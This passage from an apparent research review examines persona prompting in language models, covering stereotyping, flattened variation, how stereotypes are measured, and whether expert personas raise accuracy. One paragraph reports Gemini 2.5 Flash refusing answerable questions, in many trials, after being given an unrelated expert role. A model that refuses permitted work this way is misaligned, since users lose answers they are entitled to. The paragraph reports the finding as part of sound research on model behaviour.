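A narrow default would matter less if a persona prompt could reliably override it. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side in everyday decisions, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group, then told them to answer from the other side. The models complied early in training but did so less and less as it continued, and in most cases they could no longer even identify which of two answers fitted the requested view. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

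The training was deliberately one-sided, far more so than a real developer's, so the experiment shows a possible cause of bad personas but not how common that cause is. Extra training in recognising each side's answers restored much of the lost ability without changing the default much.

### Essentialization and the coverage test

The third problem lies in the prompt, so better training data would not remove it. An instruction to speak as a Black woman specifies only race and gender, and implies that they matter to the answer. GPT-4 responded to this instruction with openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", and when told to speak as a White man, it wrote "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues object that such prompts present identities as rigid and innate, which can make people see groups as more different than they are.

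*Personas Are Not People* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that the same person behaves differently at work, at home and among strangers, so any persona with fixed attributes will miss that variation, however much detail a developer adds. This is a serious problem for simulating someone's life over several months, but it matters less for a single attack prompt, which has to be right about only one moment.

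Developers often use demographic labels just to get a wider range of responses. Wang and colleagues tested whether the labels are needed for that. They asked for a comment on a friend's plan to move to another planet, possible harms of an app that rents out personalities, and views on chatbots in therapy. They compared demographic prompts with prompts that used political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs, or random personas written by crowdworkers, with details like a cat named George. For each type of prompt, they used three identities and collected 33 answers from each. They also included prompts with no identity.

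Every model could reach its highest coverage, measured as the number of distinct meanings among its answers, without demographic labels. Random personas generally gave the highest coverage on three of the models, while star signs and personality types did well on Wizard Vicuna. Prompts without an identity generally gave the lowest coverage.

If star signs such as Gemini, Scorpio and Capricorn can widen the range of answers as much as race or age, then a wider range is little evidence that a model knows anything about the people described. Almost any variation in the prompt may have the same effect. The random personas also had an unfair advantage on one measure, because models kept mentioning the cat and similar details in their answers. Nobody compared these answers with human ones, so the test does not show whether the extra range included anything that real users would say.

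*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that both ordinary personas and specially chosen creative ones produced more varied ideas than no persona. The difference between the two kinds of persona was smaller in newer models.

### Do newer models do the same?

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between members, outsiders and models on any model from 2025 or 2026, so whether current models still sound more like outsiders is an open question. Some related studies suggest that stereotypes persist but vary from model to model. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1's Republican and Democratic personas followed a stereotype of hostility to the other party, while Gemini's followed one of favouritism towards their own.

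Models can also err by being too positive. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote in their place. The real posts often described serious difficulties, while the models' posts tended to be uplifting. In the 2023 study, by contrast, models exaggerated how hard life is for people of various races, even more than outsiders did. Training a model to describe a group more positively may just make its answers inaccurate in a different way.

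#### Less variety within groups, more difference between them

Researchers have tested flattening much more often. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. These detailed personas were about as accurate as personas with 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect), but somewhat better at predicting which participants would score higher than others. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), the detailed personas' answers varied less than the real participants' on 154 of 164 outcomes.

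Chen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of flattening. They compared real survey answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The most capable models exaggerated this link at least as much as the smallest one.

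The two findings are compatible. Suppose two equally large groups rate banks at 2.9 and 3.1 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The variance between the groups is 0.01 and the variance within them is 1, so membership explains about 1% of the total variance. If the standard deviation within each group falls to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, the variance within the groups falls to 0.01 and membership explains 50%. Flattening alone can therefore turn a weak tendency into a stereotype, because it makes an individual's answer much easier to guess from the label without exaggerating the difference between the groups.

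Models also seem to exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions. The persona details explained 19% of the variance in the human answers. In the models' answers, the same details produced variance equal to 62% (Gemini) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the human total. Reduced variation within groups could not alone cause that increase. Repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12% as much as real people with similar profiles. Suchecki and Florès consider preference training a plausible cause of this missing variety but do not claim to have shown it.

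A demographic label can also have little effect on a model's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. On 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the answers, and Qwen3-32B's most liberal and most conservative personas clustered around the same middle rating. On a personality questionnaire, increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to fill the gaps between the models' answers and the human range. Personas that lack variety can apparently be stereotyped on one task and show no particular views on another.

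Combining labels doesn't help much either. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predict how groups such as Black Republicans would answer American opinion polls. Each label used alone produced a characteristic pattern of errors, so a model that used both labels should have made both kinds of error. In 75 to 81% of cases, the model's errors matched one label's pattern better than the two patterns combined. A model that combined labels perfectly would score about 40% on this measure, and one that always dropped a label would score 84%, so these models came close to always dropping one.

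The models most consistently dropped race and religion, the labels that had the strongest influence on real people's opinions. Instructions to consider both identities made no useful difference in the two models that received them. The persona file for Sarah D., the stay-at-home mother in Austin, lists her race, religion, politics and wealth, but a model might well answer as if it listed only her politics.

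## How is stereotyping in persona text measured, and what has been found?

Stereotypes in free text are hard to measure because a model can stereotype a group without writing anything false or rude. Researchers have counted the words that set a group apart, measured how far an identity crowds out the topic, asked readers for their impressions, and recorded the traits that models add without being asked. They have found stereotypes with all four methods, in models from 2022 to 2026. Readers notice some of the stereotypes but tend to find the text just as believable.

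### Words that set a group apart

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics. English marks a plural noun with an "s" and leaves the singular unmarked. Writers treat social groups similarly. American texts often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. Readers assume the unmarked group by default.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders, making 15 combinations. For each combination, they collected 15 responses to each of six prompts from each model, for a total of 2,700 self-descriptions across both models. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in a marked group's descriptions than in the default group's, taking White as the default race and man as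 the default gender. For Black women, a word had to appear significantly more often than in descriptions of White personas and also significantly more often than in descriptions of men.

Suppose that "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words written as Black women and 5 times in 10,000 words written as White people. The log-odds ratio, which compares the two rates, is about ln 8, or 2.08. Its standard error is roughly √(1/40 + 1/5) = 0.47, so the ratio is 4.4 standard errors above zero, and the method requires only 1.96. A word that appears four times in one set and once in the other is only 1.2 standard errors above zero, so it does not count. (The full method also uses the remaining texts to steady the estimates for rare words.)

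These are some of the words that the method picked out:

| Persona | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| Black | strength, community, resilience, crown |
| Asian | petite, silky, delicate, heritage |
| Middle-Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, beard |
| Latine | vibrant, passionate, dancing, family |
| Nonbinary | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

The words for White personas were mostly plain descriptions of colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles".

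Compliments can be stereotypes too, and a filter for insults would flag almost nothing in these personas. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 on a standard sentiment program's scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The models used "resilient" and "resilience" mainly for Black women and other women of colour, and Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. Even attempts to counter a stereotype can single a group out. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, perhaps because developers had trained the model to avoid portraying them as dependent.

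The method detects differences between groups, and a difference may be accurate, since many Middle-Eastern women do wear headscarves. It can also pick up differences that only reflect grammar. One of the distinguishing words for Asian personas was "an", presumably because people write "an Asian woman" but "a White woman". The method also misses any cliché that a model gives equally to every group.

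#### Were the models worse than people?

The researchers compared the models' personas with descriptions from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and also imagined being of the other race. They counted words from published lists of stereotypes about each race and found that these words made up a larger share of the models' personas than of the human descriptions.

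This is weaker evidence than the word table. The models used only the favourable or neutral words on the lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 used more of these supposedly Black stereotypes in its White personas than in its Black ones, so the list probably misses most of what matters. The comparison also covered only two races, and the researchers did not search the human descriptions for distinguishing words.

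### The same questions for people and models

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, did run that search on human text. They asked Americans six open questions on topics such as their average day, values and skills. Removing 15 people whose answers looked machine-written left 126 participants. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant, under four prompts that ranged from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, country of birth and relationship status.

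Compared with White personas, the models' Hispanic personas stood out for words such as "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", while Hispanic participants stood out for "technical", "science", "god" and "learning". The models' Black personas stood out for "resilience", "jazz" and "uplift", and Black participants for "analytical", "career" and "tech". In one full-profile example from the 2025 preprint by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the model wrote as a Black woman in engineering and gave resilience as one of her most defining traits. A real participant wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate, and spending "too much quality time in doctors' offices".

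In the human lists, two of the words that set Asian participants apart were "math" and "anime", which most readers would call stereotypes if a model had produced them. A list of a model's distinguishing words therefore cannot show misportrayal without a list from the group's members to compare it with.

The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did, and the gap was larger for some groups than for others. When the prompt gave only race, the models' White personas scored 1.68 for variety of meaning and their Asian personas 1.11, while White and Asian participants scored 1.92 and 1.86. The published formula is an average distance that cannot go much above 1 for groups this large, so the actual calculation must have used some other scale. The order of the scores is therefore more trustworthy than their size. A full profile raised the models' overall score slightly,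 from 1.62 to 1.71, compared with 1.91 for people.

However, the models and the participants had slightly different tasks. Each prompt assigned the model a race, whereas the six questions did not remind participants of theirs. This difference probably matters, because in the human data behind *Marked Personas*, the most stereotyped descriptions came from people imagining they were Black. Role-playing may therefore explain some of the gap, as it may in Wang and colleagues' study.

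### When the persona crowds out the topic

When asked to comment as a nonbinary person on how to read guitar music, GPT-4 wrote about self-expression beyond the limits of gender and praised guitarists for being accepting. When asked to comment as a man, it praised a guide's clear explanations and said it was now more confident with sheet music.

The nonbinary comment is a caricature, meaning text that exaggerates what marks out a persona at the expense of the topic it should address. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, devised a way to measure this (the name stands for context, model, persona and topic):

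1. Generate 100 comments from a nonbinary person about guitar music. For comparison, generate 100 comments about guitar music from "a person", and 100 from a nonbinary person with no topic given.
2. Train a classifier to tell the nonbinary guitar comments from the ordinary guitar comments, then test it on comments it has not seen. Its accuracy is the individuation score. If it does no better than guessing (0.5), the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature to measure.
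3. Compare the ordinary guitar comments with the nonbinary comments that had no topic, and find the words that distinguish each set. These might be "chord" and "fret" for the topic, and "gender" and "inclusive" for the persona.
4. Convert the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Subtract the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words. The result is an axis that points from guitar music towards nonbinary identity.
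5. Measure how closely each set of comments lines up with the axis, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

The exaggeration score is then

(c − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic)

where c is the average similarity for the comments under test, c_topic is the average for comments with a topic but no persona, and c_persona is the average for comments with a persona but no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona made no difference along this axis. A score of 1 means that the comments lie as far towards the persona as if the prompt had never mentioned guitars.

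Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the persona words average (0.8, 0.2) and the topic words average (0.2, 0.8), the axis is (0.6, −0.6).

| Comments | Embedding | Similarity to axis | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on guitar music | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.514 | 0 |
| A nonbinary person on guitar music, mostly about chords | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.196 | 0.31 |
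| A nonbinary person on guitar music, mostly about gender | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.371 | 0.86 |
| A nonbinary person, no topic | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.514 | 1 |

For the third row, the calculation is (0.371 + 0.514) / (0.514 + 0.514) = 0.86.

#### Which personas and topics scored highest?

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas: five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political positions, three ages and a plain "person". One setting was an online forum with 30 topics, each in a general and a specific version. The other was an interview with 30 contentious questions from opinion surveys. They generated 100 outputs for every combination of persona, topic and setting.

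In the interviews, the classifier identified every persona with more than 95% accuracy, so individuation could not separate the bad cases from the mild ones. The exaggeration score was more useful. On the forum, it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five.

General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, led by health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. The caricature score fell as the researchers narrowed the health topic through five levels of detail. They therefore recommend specific topics, though the guitar comments show that a model can still stray from a narrow topic.

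#### The vacuum cleaner

The "woman" persona had one of the lower scores. Yet when GPT-4 wrote as a woman without an assigned topic, its review praised a vacuum cleaner for making "my cleaning routine so much easier and efficient". As a man, it reviewed a smartphone and a laptop.

The formula partly explains why the vacuum cleaner went undetected. Text with a persona and no topic is the baseline, so it scores 1 for every persona, whatever it contains. The vacuum cleaner would raise the score for "woman" only if it appeared in comments about something else, such as guitar music. A stereotype that suits the topic can also go undetected. If a woman writing about food always cooks for her husband and children, her comments are still about food, so the score can stay low. Cheng and colleagues report that the comments written as women contained various other gender stereotypes and still scored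 low, and they warn that a low score does not mean a text is free of stereotypes.

A high score is also hard to interpret because the study did not collect human comments for comparison. A real nonbinary person writing about health might well mention gender, but the score can't be used to tell how often. It measures how far a model's text, here from GPT-4 in 2023, shifts towards that model's own portrayal of a group.

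### What readers notice

The simplest test is to ask people whether a persona seems stereotypical or realistic. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) had ten people with experience in human-computer interaction each write a persona from imagination. Half of them had never written one before. GPT-4o wrote ten more, and 54 laypeople rated all 20 on a seven-point scale without knowing which ones GPT-4o had written.

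Readers rated the AI personas as more informative, consistent, positive and clear, with large effects (r between 0.56 and 0.60, where 0.5 counts as large). They also rated the AI personas as more stereotypical, with a medium effect (r = 0.31). The two sets did not differ significantly in how believable, relatable or likable they seemed.

A developer who picks personas for clarity and useful detail may well pick the more stereotyped ones. The ten personas GPT-4o wrote were all between 27 and 50 and had white-collar jobs in technology, business or management. One was Jane Doe, a digital marketer who spends her free time trying out digital marketing strategies. The human-written personas included a ten-year-old who loves birds, a firefighter, a gardener and an unemployed person.

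Not all of their personas were subtle, though. Henriette Bauer, for example, is a 72-year-old retired secretary who loves baking, fears computers and leaves all technology to her husband. Since none of the authors had interviewed users, the study compares two sets of imagined people and cannot show which is closer to real people. Each set also had only ten personas, and GPT-4o might have produced better ones with a longer prompt.

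#### Why realism is a poor test

The readers' comments show that judgments of realism can be unreliable. One reader doubted a human-written persona who played Pokémon Go because "nobody" plays it any more, although real people do have unfashionable hobbies. Another thought a stereotypical older gardener who feared technology must be based on someone the author had in mind, while other readers took stereotypes as a sign that a machine had written the persona.

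In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience of. A tester who has never worked in a care home may know carers mainly from television and news reports. If the model drew on the same material, its version of Grace will seem realistic to that tester. Sighted judges had a similar difficulty with the false accounts of blindness in Arsal and colleagues' experiment.

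Ratings from carers would be more informative. *The Impostor is Among Us* did not match readers to personas in this way, so its results cannot show how much better readers who share a persona's experience would do.

### Traits that nobody specified

A model can follow every stated trait of a persona and still fill in the unstated ones with stereotypes. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested this on five open models. The researchers assigned personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, and had the models answer questionnaires, write essays and social media posts, and chat. GPT-4o then labelled the free text for all four kinds of trait, including those the prompt had not mentioned.

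Their measure of consistency was normalised entropy:

−Σ P log P / log n

Here P is the share of responses with a given label, n is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over the labels. The entropy is 0 if every response is labeled extroverted, 0.47 if nine in ten are, and 1 if the responses split evenly.

In Qwen-2.5 32B, whose results the researchers treat as representative, sad personas came across as more introverted, less conscientious and less open to experience than happy ones. Economically right-wing personas were less agreeable than left-wing ones. Every occupation persona except the economist was extroverted. Where no stereotype applied, the models mostly defaulted to a happy, conscientious and agreeable character.

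In chats, the assigned traits were no more consistent than the unassigned ones. For example, political personas rarely revealed their politics when asked about their taste in music. They may have failed to stay in character, but most real people also discuss music without mentioning politics, and perfect consistency could be a sign of caricature. Entropy cannot be used to tell a believable person from a stereotype, and the study included no real economists for comparison.

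#### Stereotype or plain invention?

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, separated stereotyped guesses from other invented details. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, typically a job and a hobby or two, and asked for outputs such as a dating profile, a birthday gift or a description of the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by whether they restated a fact, reasonably followed from one, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis.

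Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotypes or inventions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. On average, 31% of claims were inventions and 10.5% were stereotypes, so stereotypes made up about a quarter of the unsupported claims. The share of stereotypes was highest, at 20%, when models described an apartment they knew nothing about. They inferred a modern, functional design from the user's job as a software engineer, and invented warm lighting and a few plants.

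All of this is error in a memory system for real users, but invention is the purpose of a persona prompt, as with Marta's tomato blight. This benchmark does not answer the useful questions about personas, which are whether the invented details resemble those of real lives and whether they differ from one persona to the next. If a model put plants in all 150 apartments, the benchmark would count each plant as a separate invention and would not show the repetition.

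When the prompt described a user who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, 44.8% of the models' claims were unsupported. The rate was 37.0% for users who defied a stereotype, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The gap appeared in every model. A conventional description seems to lead models to infer more than the prompt supports.

Having a model check its own work is risky. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7% as unsupported. The judge seems fairly reliable, though only one human annotator checked it. On a sample of 400 claims, the two agreed 95% of the time about whether a claim was unsupported.

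### Stereotypes across a whole set

Some stereotypes show up only across many personas, such as when most of the gay men in a set are hairdressers. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured how strongly personal attributes go together across 120,000 personas from 12 models. Its statistic, a version of Cramér's V, is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly linked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the least biased models, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini among the most, so newer models are not reliably better. Some attributes also go together in real life, so the model with the lowest score does not necessarily produce the most accurate personas.

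*StereoTales* (2026) extended this kind of analysis to stories by 23 models in ten languages, compared with two OpenAI models and one language in *Marked Personas*. It had 247 people in the UK rate the associations, but they are outsiders to many of the cultures involved, so their ratings may have the same weakness as other outsiders' judgements of realism.

Comparing personas with real populations can show who is missing. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the race and gender of generated workers in 41 occupations with real workforce data. Black workers had almost vanished from most occupations and remained mainly in a few stereotyped roles, although by one reading the models had reduced stereotypes about them. Searching the personas for stereotyped words would not reveal this, because the missing workers have no personas to search.

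Similarly, an overall accuracy score can hide a loss of national differences in a simulated population. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) took real answers to the World Values Survey and moved each country's answers 20% of the way towards the average for all countries. This removed 38% of the measured divergence between countries. Yet on a standard measure of distance from the real answers, the shifted answers had an error only 0.5% as large as a typical model's.

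## Does telling a model that it is an expert give it expertise?

Telling a model that it is an expert usually doesn't give it expertise, at least on questions with a right answer. A prompt such as "You are an expert in physics" rarely makes a model more accurate on physics questions, and sometimes makes it less accurate. Such prompts tend to make responses longer, more technical and less clear, though they can also lead the model to raise relevant points it would otherwise have left out.

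### Hard questions with known answers

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, gave six models two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with unrestricted use of the web. The second was 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options. The models were from OpenAI and Google, dated from 2024 and 2025, and included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

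Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert, in either the question's subject or a different one. Others said it was a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the prompt without a persona on any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave five of the six models no significant improvement, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so the effect may be specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

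The three low-knowledge personas (a toddler, a young child and a layperson) often lowered accuracy. On GPQA, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler significantly lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and the layperson lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's. But the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA by 9.8 points, the only significant gain on that test. This gain may be due to chance, since a young child knows little about PhD-level chemistry and a few of the study's dozens of comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance.

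Mismatched expertise caused a different problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to be an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The model could answer the same questions without that instruction, although a real economist, for example, might well decline a physics question.

An older, broader experiment had a similar result. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on nine open models with 2,410 factual questions, and no role was significantly better than giving the model no role. Telling a model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results did raise accuracy, but with 162 attempts a model will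 often give the right answer under some role by luck. Methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

#### Losses that are not lost knowledge

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found clearer losses in small models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a detailed description of about 150 tokens (words or word fragments).

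One of their examples is to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly found that only one of the 36 outcomes is below 3 and answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3. The persona can't have erased the model's information about dice, so the model must have failed to use it.

The largest drop probably has even less to do with knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing and roughly what a model would get by always picking the same letter. The "expert" prompt for these questions also described only a helpful assistant instead of a social scientist.

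Hu and colleagues found that expert personas helped on other tasks. An AI judge gave higher ratings to answers written with these personas in five of eight categories of open-ended questions, with gains of 0.60 points out of 10 for science and technology and 0.65 for extracting information from text. One email's rating rose from 7 to 9 when a writing persona led the model to add a subject line, a polite greeting and a numbered list. A "safety monitor" persona increased refusals on 79 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more prompts. But the persona's full description included instructions to look for harm and keep firm boundaries, so the model may simply have followed them.

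### Evidence that expert personas help

The strongest evidence for expert personas comes from specialised questions. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested seven models with 162 personas and 30 versions of "helpful assistant". They ranked the prompts by accuracy on all of MMLU, on a broad field such as the humanities, and on a narrow subject such as law. The table gives the average rank of each group of experts, with the best member's rank in parentheses; lower ranks are better.

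| Personas | All questions | Broad field | Own subject | No persona, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 75 (64) | 44 (24) | 4 (1) | 2 |
| Technology | 60.3 (37) | 26.3 (11) | 22.7 (5) | 22 |
| Psychologist | 56 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Health care | 90.6 (32) | 73.1 (18) | 58.6 (4) | 1 |

All four groups did better as the questions moved closer to their expertise, but only one group, which consisted of a single psychologist persona, clearly beat having no persona. The best law and technology personas also beat it, but their group averages fell slightly short. In health, having no persona was best of all. The health group's average may have been poor because it included an orthodontist and a veterinarian, but a developer would still have to guess which of its 11 members would do well. The ranks also don't show how large the differences were. Across three tests, GPT-4's best and worst personas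 were only 4.6 points apart on average, compared with 20.8 for GPT-3.5.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They told 20 models to act as an expert and reason step by step, then compared the results with those from the question alone and from the question with only the step-by-step instruction. Across seven tests, the expert prompt beat the better of these two baselines in about two-thirds of cases.

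Their method gave the expert prompts an advantage, though, because for each open model they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions within the prompt and reported only the best of the six scores. Suppose every prompt has a true accuracy of 70% on a 250-question test. The standard error of each score is then √(0.7 × 0.3/250), or about 2.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best of six scores would average 3.7 points above the true accuracy, and the better of two baselines only 1.6 points above it. The expert prompt would therefore score about two points higher with no real benefit. This advantage is probably smaller in practice because the prompts share the same questions, but Khan and colleagues did no significance tests, which might have distinguished small gains from luck.

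The largest gain, from 23% to 67% on algebra problems for Gemma3-12b, is too big to be luck. But each problem had five options, so the baseline was close to the 20% expected from guessing, even though the same model scored about 85% on another mathematics test. The persona may have fixed the form of the model's answers more than its algebra. The same model's score on a test of common sense and elementary science fell from 85% to 51%.

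Most irrelevant roles lowered accuracy, which suggests that the choice of role matters. GPT-4o-mini solved only 20.1% of the algebra problems as a poet. But it solved 79.5% as a politician, slightly more than the 78.7% it solved in its best expert role.

### What an expert persona ought to do

Most of these studies ask what personas do. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began with what they ought to do, and set three requirements:

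- **Expertise advantage.** An expert in the subject should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is the accuracy with the expert persona minus the accuracy without one, and it should not be negative.
- **Robustness.** Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. The measure is the same subtraction for the worst persona in a set of irrelevant ones, and it should be zero.
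- **Fidelity.** Relevant details should matter in the expected order, so that a graduate does better than someone who left after primary school. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected order with the observed one.

τ is the number of persona pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If personas with primary, high school, college and graduate education score 50, 54, 60 and 58%, five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect order.

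Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the expert persona did no significant harm on 78 to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with moderately specialised expert personas, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. When Gemma-2-27b played very narrow specialists, it did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

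The models did badly on robustness. Adding a name or favourite colour to the persona significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. The measure uses the worst of 12 names or six colours, so it partly reflects chance, but drops that large are hard to dismiss. A developer who adds a name and a hobby to make an expert persona more lifelike could also make the model less accurate.

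The clearest gains came from personas that another model wrote after reading the question. For a mathematics problem, the persona might be an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds numbers up. Such a persona gives the model a hint about which concept to use, as well as a role. Fixed expert personas, such as "an expert in math", had no significant benefit on average.

### Sounding like an expert and answering like one

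An expert's response uses the field's vocabulary, but it should also be correct and cover what matters. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored several of these qualities separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the responses from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. Some prompts simply told the model to be an expert, while others gave it one of 38 detailed roles. A program chose the role for each question by similarity of meaning, sometimes with another model making the final choice.

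| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 |
| Role chosen by similarity and a model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 |

Giving the model a role made its answers deeper but less clear, and did not make them more accurate. The average score across all six qualities hardly moved (4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the last method), so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed these changes. Roles helped a little with requests for advice, such as one about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, but they worsened explanations of topics such as how interest rates affect inflation.

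The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, and responses generated with the retrieved roles were much longer. The higher depth ratings may therefore partly reflect the judge's bias toward long, technical text.

Evidence from newer models suggests that assigning a role changes more than vocabulary. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role with responses to the same requests without the role. An AI judge scored the responses using detailed checklists, and its depth scores agreed well with those of three people. With the role, depth scores rose for seven of the eight models, by 7.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and almost 20 for some Qwen models, but did not rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after the researchers controlled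 for response length.

In one case, a user asked for help predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model generated a description of a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer covered how to handle the small number of septic patients in the data. It also included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The second answer was substantively better, although a data scientist would not obviously know about fluids and brain swelling.

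The AI models that judged the responses disagreed on whether they had also become more correct, so Ji and colleagues do not claim a general gain in accuracy. All eight models became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and their success rates fell by 17 to 30 points. Responses from six of the eight also contained slightly more unsupported details, mostly because they had more content overall. In one Qwen model, the most common unsupported details were statistics and the names of people or institutions, which make a response sound authoritative.

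The models seemed to pick up a role's tone more easily than its perspective, a problem similar to that of the demographic personas in earlier sections. This finding is tentative because human raters often disagreed with the judge about tone.

### Why the label adds no knowledge

A model without a search tool can draw only on what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. The prompt "You are a pharmacist" contains no information about which tablets release their drug slowly, so if the model correctly names one, it either learned this in training or guessed.

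The label can still change which knowledge the model uses. Imagine that a model gets a question about crushing tablets right 90% of the time when it writes like a pharmacist and 30% of the time when it writes like a casual forum post. If it writes like a pharmacist in a share w of its responses, its accuracy is

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w)

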